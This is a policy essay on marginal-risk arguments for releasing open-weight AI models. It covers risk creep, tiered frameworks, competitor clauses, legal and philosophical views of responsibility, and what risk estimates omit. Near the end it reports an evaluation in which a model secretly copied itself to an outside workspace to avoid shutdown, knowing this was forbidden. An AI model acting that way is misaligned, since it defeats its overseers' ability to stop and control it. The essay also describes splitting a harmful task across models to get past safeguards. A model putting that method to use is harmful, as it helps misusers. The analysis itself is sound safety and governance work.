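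Even if a new model is no more capable than one already available, releasing it adds no risk only under conditions that may not hold. Williams and colleagues set out the conditions under which misuse would stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to the level of a rival's, and much the same conditions apply to publishing a second set of weights. Criminals would have to know about the first model already, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely, since models with different strengths may do more harm in combination. A second model can also add accidental harm. The harm from bad medical advice, for instance, grows with the number of people who receive it, even if an equally unreliable model is already in use.

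Defences may also improve between releases. Write D for the sum of all the changes in risk that happen between one release and the next. The formula then becomes

total change = sum of the marginal risks + D

If defenders lower the yearly chance by 0.2 points in each of the eleven intervals between the twelve releases, D is −2.2 points and the chance ends at 2.4% instead of 4.6%. If they lower it by 0.35 points each time, the chance ends at 0.75%, below where it started. In both cases the increase since the start stays under 2.0 points throughout, so even the cap would allow all twelve releases.

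Whether D is that negative probably depends on the harm. AI agents that find unknown software flaws let defenders fix them early, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says Google's Big Sleep agent reportedly helped foil an attempt to exploit one in 2025. The report also cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. It finds little concrete evidence on how well most measures to strengthen society's defences work against AI-related harms. A developer who counts on better defences to offset a release therefore has a much better case for software flaws than for pathogens, but even for software would need to show that defenders are keeping up.

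D can also be positive. After a release, people retrain the model, connect it to new tools and share modified copies, all of which may make it more dangerous than it was at release. Tse and colleagues note that a comparison at the time of release does not establish how much harm a model could cause later, and they want developers to test again after material changes, such as new tools. Any such increase raises the total without appearing in the marginal risk of any release, and it becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

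Supporters of gradual release also argue that, in the splitting example, three steps of 0.3 points have the same result as one step of 0.9 only if nobody learns anything along the way. If the first, weaker model sets off a wave of fraud, banks can respond and the developer can cancel or change the next two releases. Early releases can reduce both the number and the size of later steps. This is a good reason to prefer three steps to one, at least if the developer is going to publish the full model anyway.

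But the value of the warning depends on how soon the harm becomes visible. If releases are monthly and their effects take six months to show, another six releases will have added 1.8 points by the time anyone sees the effects of the first, and nobody can recall those weights. Rare disasters give hardly any warning. Even if the yearly chance of an attack stayed at 4.6%, the chance of ten years without one would be 62%. People could learn about fraud or intimate imagery from early releases, but they would learn little about pandemics from a decade without an attack.

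Developers can also look for warning signs before they publish the weights. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3, a 2026 model from Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind their framework. Z.AI first had selected security partners test the model, then offered wider access through a programming interface, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Stages like these keep some of the benefit of gradual release while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

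### Warnings and remedies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases into a substantial increase in total risk, even if each one appears acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and describes how several models can each stay below a developer's threshold for "net new" risk but together raise the risk considerably. This is a notable admission from an industry body, because several of its members use baselines that allow risk creep.

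The most direct remedy for this accumulation is to set a tolerable level of total risk before assessing individual releases, and to keep that level stable. Developers could still calculate marginal risk, but a small marginal risk would no longer be enough for approval if the total was already too high.

The threshold needs to be stable because it can also rise in small steps. The Frontier Model Forum expects companies to review their thresholds periodically, partly to reflect changes in the surrounding risk and in how much risk society will tolerate. Some revisions will be justified, but if reviewers raise the threshold whenever the total comes close to it, they are back to approving each small increase on its own.

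The Forum also suggests that developers commit to safety standards at least as strict as those now common in the industry, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to compare them. This would help discourage developers from racing to lower their safeguards, but it would not cap the total increase. All twelve releases in the example could meet equally strict standards and still add 0.3 points each, because the models themselves are becoming more capable.

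*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) comes closer to a fixed limit. It proposes thresholds for misuse based on expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. For hacking and biology, it divides the risk into representative scenarios, separates the harm that would occur without AI from the harm that AI adds, and uses indicators such as test scores to estimate how much a model contributes. The thresholds are meant to allow comparisons between companies, outside audits and eventually enforcement.

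Comparing each model with a world without AI counts past increases, but a limit on each model would still work only for some kinds of risk. If newer models fully replace older ones, the seventh model in the example offers attackers everything the first six did and a little more. It adds 2.1 points compared with a world without AI, so a limit of 2.0 points per model would stop it. If the models create separate risks, as with accidents, each adds 0.3 points on the same comparison, and an unlimited number would pass. A limit on all models together is needed to cover both cases.

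Aviation, like nuclear power, has a risk limit that stays the same from one product to the next. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American standard, under which the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An aircraft maker can't meet it by showing that a new plane is only slightly worse than the last one. But even this standard does not cap the total number of expected failures, which doubles if people fly twice as much at the same failure rate.

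### How a model can reach a lighter tier without changing

Tse and colleagues also warn about compounding. They advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release, but do not specify how often. But another part of their framework makes accumulation easier to miss, because it scales precautions to the gap between an open-weight model and the best closed models.

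The framework has three tiers. Releases that exceed the closed frontier warrant the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. Releases level with it need standardised tests and shared safety guidance. Releases well below it need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry and the open-model community.

Suppose an open-weight model and the best closed model both score 80 on a test of dangerous capability. If the developer published the weights now, the model would be in the middle tier. Instead, the developer waits a year, and by then the best closed model scores 120. The open-weight model still scores 80, but it now qualifies for the lightest tier because it is well below the frontier.

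An attacker whom closed services turn away gains as much from a model's weights as they would have a year earlier, unless something else has changed. Publishing the weights might be safer by then if defenders have used better closed models to fix software flaws, or if other open-weight models already offer the same capability. But progress in closed models does not establish that either has happened.

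A developer that always stays 40 points behind the frontier would publish a model scoring 80 when the frontier is at 120, one scoring 120 when the frontier is at 160, and one scoring 160 when it reaches 200. If a gap of 40 points is considered well below the frontier, all three models qualify for the lightest tier, even though the second is as capable as the best closed model was when the first came out.

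Tiers still make sense because testers are scarce and a capability that has been in closed models for a year is better understood than a new one. Under the framework, developers should also suspend the release of any model that crosses a "red line" for unacceptable risk in an area such as hacking or biological weapons, regardless of its distance from the frontier. But that distance mainly determines how closely developers examine a model, and simplified testing is less likely to reveal that a model has crossed a red line. Developers could avoid this problem by tying the intensity of testing to fixed levels of capability, so that a model scoring 120 always receives at least as much scrutiny as the first model with that score.

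A periodic review would not fully make up for light testing either, because it comes too late for weights that are already public. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that if developers find after release that a model belongs in the most dangerous category, they cannot reverse the release and can only turn to measures in the wider ecosystem.

### Ninety-five devices behind one hip implant

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long let makers of medical devices get clearance by showing that a device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, under a procedure known as 510(k). The earlier device may have been cleared the same way, so the comparisons can form a long chain.

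In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg used FDA documents to trace one of these chains back from the ASR XL, a DePuy artificial hip in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket. The chain spanned more than five decades and 95 devices, including 52 socket components and 15 ball heads and sleeves.

The FDA's July 2008 clearance of larger sizes of the implant, late in the chain, shows how little evidence a comparison could require. Innolitics's summary of the clearance lists no clinical data and gives similarities in design and materials as the basis for equivalence. It also lists DePuy's own ASR socket as one of the earlier devices used for comparison.

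In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL implant needed another operation on the hip within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy had already withdrawn the implant in Australia in 2009, citing declining demand, and recalled it worldwide in 2010.

The case shows how a series of reasonable comparisons can lead to a bad outcome. Each device may closely resemble the one before it, even though the last differs greatly from the first. Similarly, a model that is only slightly more dangerous than the previous one may be far more dangerous than the models people had in mind when they first accepted open release.

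This is still a single case, and people investigated it because the implant failed, so it doesn't show how often long chains lead to bad devices. Lack of testing may also explain more of the failure than the chain does. The 2008 clearance involved no clinical data, but OpenAI ran extensive tests before it released gpt-oss. A careful marginal-risk assessment can therefore be much better evidence than a resemblance between two designs.

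The risks also accumulate differently. A patient usually has one implant in each hip, and a new product does not endanger people who have an older one. Open-weight models all remain in circulation, and an attack using any of them can harm the same person. The implant case is therefore a stronger precedent for a standard that drifts than for risks that add up.

Two further differences make drift harder to correct in AI. First, a registry can link a failed hip to a particular product, but the victim of a fraudulent email can rarely find out which model wrote it. Second, the recall DePuy began on 23 August 2010 (FDA, *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*, 2011) could not undo past operations, but it could stop hospitals from implanting more of the devices. The developer of an open-weight model cannot stop further use of the copies people already have.

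### How large a cap, from when, and for whom

A cap on total risk would prevent this drift, but somebody has to choose its size. In the twelve-release example, a cap of 2.0 points means accepting up to three times the original chance of an attack. Someone who depends on open-weight models for their work may find this reasonable, while a hospital that expects to be a target may not. Better measurements could show how close the total is to the cap, but not how large the cap should be. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that decisions about acceptable risks and benefits ultimately require public debate and suitable institutions.

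The starting date for a cap on added risk matters as much as the cap's size. In the previous section's example, the yearly chance was 1.0% before AI and 1.8% with today's models. A cap of 2.0 percentage points allows a total of 3.0% if it counts from before AI and 3.8% if it counts from today. Counting from today excludes the risk that earlier developers added. This may be the only practical choice, since nobody can recall the weights they released, but it favours the companies that released models first. If regulators restart the count every January, the cap limits only each year's increase.

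Developers then have to share the allowance. If regulators approve releases in order until the cap is full, the first six in the example go ahead and the seventh does not, even if it would have been the most useful. This gives every developer a reason to publish before the allowance runs out. Equal shares seem fairer but can leave part of the allowance unused. If four companies get 0.5 points each, each can publish only one model that adds 0.3 points, so the total increase is 1.2 points and 0.8 points are left over unless the companies can trade. A fifth company that starts later gets nothing. Regulators could also favour the most beneficial models, but they would have to compare very different benefits.

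Better defences raise the same issue of fairness. Suppose hospitals and banks spend enough on security to lower the yearly chance by 0.6 points. Under the cap, this makes room for two more releases. If developers made both, the public would be no safer than before, even though hospitals and banks had paid to reduce the risk. A regulator could instead lower the cap as defences improve, which would preserve the gain in safety but might prevent useful releases.

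A cap on total risk is also harder to apply than a limit on marginal risk. Williams and colleagues explain that the absolute risk of a catastrophe is hard to estimate because such events are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, whereas comparisons can be informative even when the underlying probabilities are uncertain. A fixed ceiling on capability, such as the "High" level that OpenAI used for gpt-oss, is a workable substitute because it stays the same when another company releases a model. But it applies to one model at a time, and the company that sets it can change it.

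No single developer can enforce a cap on the accumulated risk from everyone's releases. Ziosi and colleagues assign the problem of tracking that risk jointly to developers, researchers, outside evaluators, standards bodies and intergovernmental organisations. These groups would also need a plan for when the total reaches the cap. Since nobody can withdraw open weights, the plan would have to rely on better defences, stricter control of closed models and fewer new releases. Much of the burden would fall on people who had no part in the releases that used up the allowed risk.

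## Responsibility when others already offer the same capability

A company that publishes its model weights after several rivals have done so can argue that its release adds almost nothing to the danger, because anyone who wants such a model can already download one. It can then conclude that it has done almost nothing wrong. Versions of this argument from availability appear in company safety policies, and the European Union seems to accept it in one narrow area.

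The argument has a factual premise and a moral one. The factual premise is that a release adds little risk if a comparable model is already available. Evidence about criminals, users and models can support or refute that premise. The moral premise is that a developer is responsible only for the difference its own release makes. Someone who rejects the moral premise can accept that the difference is tiny and still think the developer did wrong.

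### Does a second model add nothing?

Williams and colleagues tested the factual premise in an October 2025 brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London. Each of the three conditions from the previous section can fail for ordinary reasons. Criminals may not know about the first model, may find it hard to switch to it, or may gain something from using both.

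Criminals may not know which model would help them most. They may try a famous model that refuses, unaware that an obscure one would answer. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people would misuse a model of a certain ability if they had one. A little-known developer publishes such a model, and 200 of them find it and get it running. Then a famous company publishes an equally capable model with better documentation, and 700 of them get it running, including the first 200. The second release adds 500 misusers, more than twice as many as the first.

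Switching models is usually easy, but moving from a closed model to an open-weight one is harder because it may require expensive hardware and some technical skill. So a company that loosens the safeguards on its chat service because an open-weight model would answer the same questions may be helping people who could not have run that model themselves.

Combinations of models pose the hardest problem for the premise. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that an attacker can split a harmful task between models. A strong model that refuses harmful requests does the difficult parts, which look harmless on their own, and a weak model without safeguards does the easy parts that the strong one would refuse. A model can therefore add risk even if it is less capable than every other model available.

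The premise is even weaker for accidents. If one in 10,000 users of a poorly guarded model gets dangerous medical advice and acts on it, a model with two million users harms 200 people. A second model that is just as bad and attracts five million new users harms another 500. The total stays the same only if all of the second model's users come from the first. Williams and colleagues expect "AI psychosis" and assistance with suicide to also grow with the number of users.

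Each additional AI system adds another chance of loss of control, in which a system escapes human oversight. If two systems each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. The availability of the first does not reduce the risk from the second. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code.

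The premise is strongest when applied to skilled attackers. A government hacking unit knows what models exist and has the hardware to run them, so one more similar model may add very little to what it can do. The premise is also strong when applied to how carefully a company should guard its weights against theft, because a spy has little reason to steal a model when an equally good one is free to download.

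The European Union's rules seem to follow this reasoning. Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Williams and colleagues, Commitment 6 of the code, on security, appears to let companies assess security risks relative to open models. It is less clear whether they may do the same for safety risks, which the code covers separately in Commitment 5. The distinction is sensible because freely available weights elsewhere make a model less worth stealing but do not improve a chatbot's medical advice.

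### What a company would have to find out

Before relying on the argument, a company needs to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not raise the total risk by much. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish any of this reliably.

Companies struggle to assess the risks of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company that judges a rival's model from its published scores has less information, and the rival may have exaggerated them. Safeguards are even harder to compare, because a company may keep some of them secret and others may not show in the model's behaviour. The company making the comparison also has a financial incentive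 to conclude that its rival's model is dangerous and poorly safeguarded, because it could then spend less on its own safeguards.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, test it thoroughly and confirm that its safeguards can be removed. A closed developer that cites an open-weight rival therefore has stronger evidence that the capability is already available than one that cites another closed service.

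But testing does not determine how much extra risk is too much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company that promises not to raise the total risk "meaningfully", without defining the word, keeps wide discretion over how much risk it adds.

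### Competitor clauses in 2025

Thirteen developers had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them compared their own models' risk with that of competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained why they did so.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic broadened this exception in October 2024. Under the May 2025 clause quoted earlier, it might lower its required safeguards if a rival at or near a danger threshold lacked equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world. Its stated reason was that it would add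 little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a section headed "Marginal risk" to its *Preparedness Framework*. Under this section, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this provision.

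OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were, because a forecast about a rival does not satisfy them. But the promise to stay more protective than the rival does little to constrain OpenAI when the rival has published its weights. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so almost any filter on a closed service is more protective. The only real restraint in that case is OpenAI's own judgment about the overall risk.

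Google DeepMind's wording was mostly about security. Besides the comparison with less secure public models mentioned earlier, its September 2025 framework allowed weaker protection for a model's weights if the company judged that the benefits of releasing them outweighed the risks. The company argued that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. This is true of protection against theft, for the reason given above, but much less so of safeguards against accidents.

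Meta's February 2025 framework set its risk thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model reached the "critical" level only if the scenario would not occur without it. When two developers publish equivalent weights, neither model meets this condition, because the scenario could occur with the other. The condition is hard to meet even for a single release. Suppose a model raises the chance of some attack from 1% to 20%. Meta could argue that the model is not essential because the attack could have happened without it, even though the model accounts for 19 of the 20 percentage points.

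Below the critical level, Meta also weighed a model's benefits when deciding how to release it. Williams and colleagues point out that if the benefits persuade Meta to release a model with weaker safeguards, companies that compare themselves with Meta may lower their own, whether or not their models bring the same benefits.

In the worst case, the marginal-risk approach lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers. They found a closer precedent in biology, where people sometimes regard a laboratory's work with a virus as less risky if other laboratories already have the virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, whereas AI developers mostly are not.

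### What had changed by late 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the clause about lowering safeguards no longer appears in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The company no longer needs this exception because it gave up most of the rule, so removing the clause did not make the policy stricter.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks below acceptable levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations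 unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

Marginal risk now has a formal role in Anthropic's reports. If the company finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high absolute risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic also promises to say when its models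 pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

The remaining promises about competitors apply mainly to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. Neither promise covers the old clause's case, where a careless rival is level with Anthropic. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it has not promised to.

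Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new policy a plan of action and not a set of commitments. That seems right for most of it, though the disclosure rules have some value. Under the 2025 clause, a reader might have learned only that Anthropic had lowered its safeguards and considered its share of the risk small, whereas the 2026 rules require the company to show the comparison, subject to redactions.

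OpenAI changed its written policy less. In May 2026 it published a separate document on legal compliance and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August it said that it would develop the framework further, after a security incident and early signs that its Astra model had dangerous hacking abilities. It had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the Preparedness Framework and referred readers to the April 2025 update, which had introduced the marginal-risk section. Four weeks later the company was working on a framework for its new training practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

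### If it makes no difference

Suppose a second release adds no risk because others already offer the same capability. Its developer might still have done something wrong, and ethicists have long debated this kind of case.

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument that people are not to blame for an act if it makes no difference. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's meal. On the next raid, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover thought it absurd that the bandits could escape blame by spreading the theft. He proposed that if it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each person has caused a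 hundredth of it.

This answer fits harms that build up gradually, such as the small increases in the previous section. It fits poorly when one model is enough to cause the harm, because the second developer adds nothing to it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit also showed that dividing up a total can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped and it takes four people to rescue them. If you are the fourth, your share is 25 lives. But if someone else will take your place when you leave, and you could save ten other people on your own, you should save the ten, even though your share would be smaller.

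Parfit's rescue case favours thinking about marginal effects. If others will do something good without you, your time is better spent elsewhere. Defenders of the availability argument can say they apply the same reasoning to harm, since a safeguard that protects nobody uses money and staff that could go to one that works.

But Parfit also thought it a mistake to consider only the effects of a single act. An act that makes no difference by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, as with his two simultaneous shooters. To avoid including everyone's acts in the set, he counted only those of the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

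That limit matters for competitor clauses. Suppose one company publishes dangerous weights and a second follows. If the second would have published anyway, the first could not have prevented the harm by holding back, so the two cause it together. If the second published only because the first had, the first could have prevented the harm alone. Under Parfit's rule, the first company is then responsible for the harm and the second is not.

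OpenAI's clause comes closer to this excuse than Anthropic's 2025 clause did, because it applies only after a rival's release, while Anthropic could also act on a forecast. If two companies each release a model because they expect the other to do so, they cannot both claim to be following. The excuse also depends on the follower adding nothing, and the misuse and accident examples show that this will often be false.

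Later philosophers disagreed about how far a group's wrongdoing is also wrongdoing by its members. Frank Jackson argued in *Group Morality* (1987) that a group can act wrongly even though each member does the right thing given what the others are doing. On a crowded motorway where everyone drives too fast, for example, the drivers as a group should slow down, but a driver who brakes alone may cause a crash. Anthropic's 2026 argument against pausing alone has this structure. If the argument is correct, it excuses the company for keeping pace with other AI developers, but it also implies that developers as a group are moving too fast and that someone ought to slow them all down.

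Julia Nefsky argued in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if it makes no difference, as long as the outcome is still open and could fail because too few people act that way. The same idea applies to harm. While no comparable weights are public, every developer that holds back helps prevent the harm. Once thousands of copies are in circulation, holding back can no longer prevent skilled attackers from getting the capability, though it may still keep it from people who would not have found it otherwise. On this view, a developer's responsibility depends partly on when it publishes, and the first to publish has by far the weakest excuse.

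Some people reject the idea of judging an act by the difference it makes. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams thought that a theory that tells George to accept without further thought has missed something, because people are especially responsible for what they themselves do. Whether this applies to companies is debatable, since they have no integrity to lose as George does, but it may well apply to the engineers who work for them.

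### Two fires and five mines

In similar cases, courts do not always excuse a defendant whose conduct made no difference. The usual test in negligence is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, but this test fails when either of two causes would have been enough alone. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire that merged with another, probably also started by people, and the combined fire destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable because otherwise two wrongdoers could each avoid liability by blaming the other, leaving the victim with nothing.

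Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines over a career, when exposure in any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can correctly say that the worker would have become ill without the exposure in that mine, because of the other four. Yet in some jurisdictions a court would hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims when several models contribute to harming one person, for instance through non-consensual intimate images.

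In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had wrongly exposed workers to asbestos, and doctors could not determine whose fibres had caused the disease. The House of Lords allowed the claims because each employer had materially increased the risk. A victim of AI-assisted fraud who can't find out which of three models wrote the email is in much the same position as those workers. But the ruling was an exception for special circumstances, and courts may not extend it to software.

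A person who sets a fire is generally not liable for a house that another fire has already burned down, and a late developer might argue that earlier releases have already done the equivalent damage. But a model that is merely available has not yet caused any harm. If an attacker uses a later model when an earlier one would have worked equally well, the earlier model is like a fire that was approaching the house but had not reached it.

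Even with these precedents, a claimant would still have to show that publishing the weights was negligent, and a court might blame the criminal who misused them. Williams and colleagues note that competitor clauses could make a company's position worse. A company that recognises a danger, guards against it, and later drops the safeguard because a rival has none will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

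### The third developer

The LessWrong post attacking marginal risk, discussed earlier, comes from The Real AI, the AI researcher David Scott Krueger's newsletter. He imagined a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If its managers learned that a second laboratory was just as careless, that plainly would not make their own conduct acceptable.

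He is right about the laboratory, but the example does not test the moral premise because the factual premise is false in this case. Over a year, one such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic, and two together have a 21.4% chance. The second laboratory nearly doubles the danger, so anyone who calculated marginal risk correctly would also condemn it.

The commenter's example with three developers, described earlier, is a much better test. Each has an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and the first such system has a 10% chance of being safe, in which case it prevents later unsafe ones. If the developers' chances are independent, the chance that none of *n* developers builds such a system is 0.2ⁿ, so

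chance of catastrophe = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Each developer adds only a fifth as much risk as the one before, because it matters only if all the earlier ones fail to build the system. Krueger estimated that with three to ten developers, each one's marginal risk should be a third to a tenth of the total. In this example, the third developer's share is about a thirty-first. Krueger accepted the correction and noted that his estimate works better when the risks are small. If each developer had a 1% chance of building the system, the third would add about a third of the total. He also pointed out that the risks are not independent, since the companies use similar technology. If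 that technology is unsafe no matter who builds it, a third developer adds even less.

Each developer's share is small even though the total is large, because one developer that stops alone removes only 2.88 percentage points. Removing the whole 89.28% takes a government or an agreement among all three developers. A rule that lets each developer proceed because its own share is small guarantees that nobody considers stopping all three.

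In a world of eight billion people, an added 2.88-percentage-point chance that everyone dies amounts to an average of about 230 million deaths, which is not a small harm. Parfit also included ignoring small chances among the mistakes he identified, and argued that when the stakes are high enough, no chance is too small to count. The availability argument works only if the added harm is small, which a small percentage does not establish. A company could therefore fully accept the marginal method and still conclude from this example that it must not build the system.

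Krueger also noticed that when the risks are this large, the developers' interests may not conflict. A project with a 72% chance of killing everyone, including its developers, is a bad bet even for a company with no competitors. If each developer would willingly stop provided the others did, they mainly need assurance that the others will stop, which is easier to arrange than a ban that everyone has a reason to break. But real developers would probably dispute the 72% figure, and a company that thinks its own system is safe doesn't have this reason to stop.

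Another commenter objected that nobody justifies building advanced AI by saying that the marginal harm is small, and that people build it because they think their own involvement makes a good outcome more likely. Krueger replied that he was criticizing the adoption of marginal risk as an official concept, not any particular person's reasons. He said that adopting it excuses risks that nobody should take.

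Anthropic's chief executive has given the kind of justification that the commenter described. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company was founded on the idea that it could make the overall risk from AI lower than if it did not exist. It would do this by developing safety methods that others could adopt and by setting an example that would push competitors to match it. In the terms of this debate, he claims that Anthropic's marginal risk is negative.

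The claim that a developer's good example improves the industry may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument from availability. It assumes the developer can change its rivals' behaviour, whereas the argument that its own safeguards make no difference treats that behaviour as fixed. If rivals copy a developer's safeguards, they may also copy its decision to drop them, and the resulting harm would then be much larger than the developer's own small share.

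Anthropic acted on the second assumption in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei still considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but he wants legislation to slow frontier development. If competitors respond by holding back their own models, they will find it harder to argue that one company's restraint makes no difference.

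## Which harms and benefits the comparison counts

As Kapoor and colleagues made clear, even a perfect estimate of marginal risk would not settle whether a developer should release a model. Their method covers known kinds of deliberate misuse, not dangers that nobody has thought of yet. It provides no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it leaves out what people lose if a developer keeps the weights closed. In a footnote, the group also set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative. These limits are sensible for a research method, but they cause problems when a company or a regulator treats the risk estimate as a decision about release.

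### What a risk estimate leaves out

Leaving out the benefits can lead a regulator to reject a model that would do more good than harm, or to approve one that would do more harm than good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model would add $3 million a year to fraud losses and save hospitals $50 million. A regulator who rejects any release with a noticeable marginal risk would give up a net gain of $47 million. A second model would add $1 million in fraud losses and save people $200,000. It would pass a test of low marginal risk even though it would leave people $800,000 worse off overall.

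The benefits lost by not releasing a model also depend on a baseline. If a hospital can already download a similar model, it loses little when a developer keeps a new one closed. So a developer can't consistently measure a model's risks against a world full of open-weight models and its benefits against a world that has none.

Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model, in November 2026. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company wanted to ensure that the release added no risk beyond what was already in the ecosystem. It also argued that open weights let researchers inspect models and find their vulnerabilities. But researchers could already do this with Kimi K3 and other open-weight models. Beam's marginal risk should therefore be weighed against only the benefits it offers beyond those models, such as the lower computing costs that the company reports.

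An estimate that omits unknown dangers in effect sets them at zero. This is a bigger mistake for open-weight models, because a developer can publish closed weights later but can't take back published ones. Waiting to publish also delays the benefits, and it only helps if somebody is likely to learn something useful in the meantime. The estimate also omits unknown benefits.

Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk more than closed release does. That is consistent with the marginal-risk approach, but a reader can easily mistake the lack of evidence for a finding that both kinds of release carry the same risk.

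Reflection AI did assess loss of control for its model Beam. Its AI auditors gave Beam tasks in which it could weaken some control over itself. Beam never resisted a shutdown or undermined oversight. In one scenario, however, when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job, it began copying itself to an outside workspace without telling anyone, usually after acknowledging that this was forbidden. The company attributes this to a focus on finishing the task and rates the risk as "Limited", partly because people oversee the model when they use it. Once the weights are public, though, each user decides how much oversight there is.

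### Whose abilities, and at which task

Uplift experiments also involve choices. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers stop using the phrase "human uplift study" and instead name the AI system, the outcome, the people tested and the comparison. Changing any of these can change the result.

Developers differ on which attackers they worry about. Zhang searched twelve developers' safety policies for descriptions of attackers. Amazon's policy mentioned "a non-subject matter expert" in connection with biological and similar weapons. For cyberattacks, Magic's described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, had mostly published no such descriptions, although they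 have the least control over their models after release.

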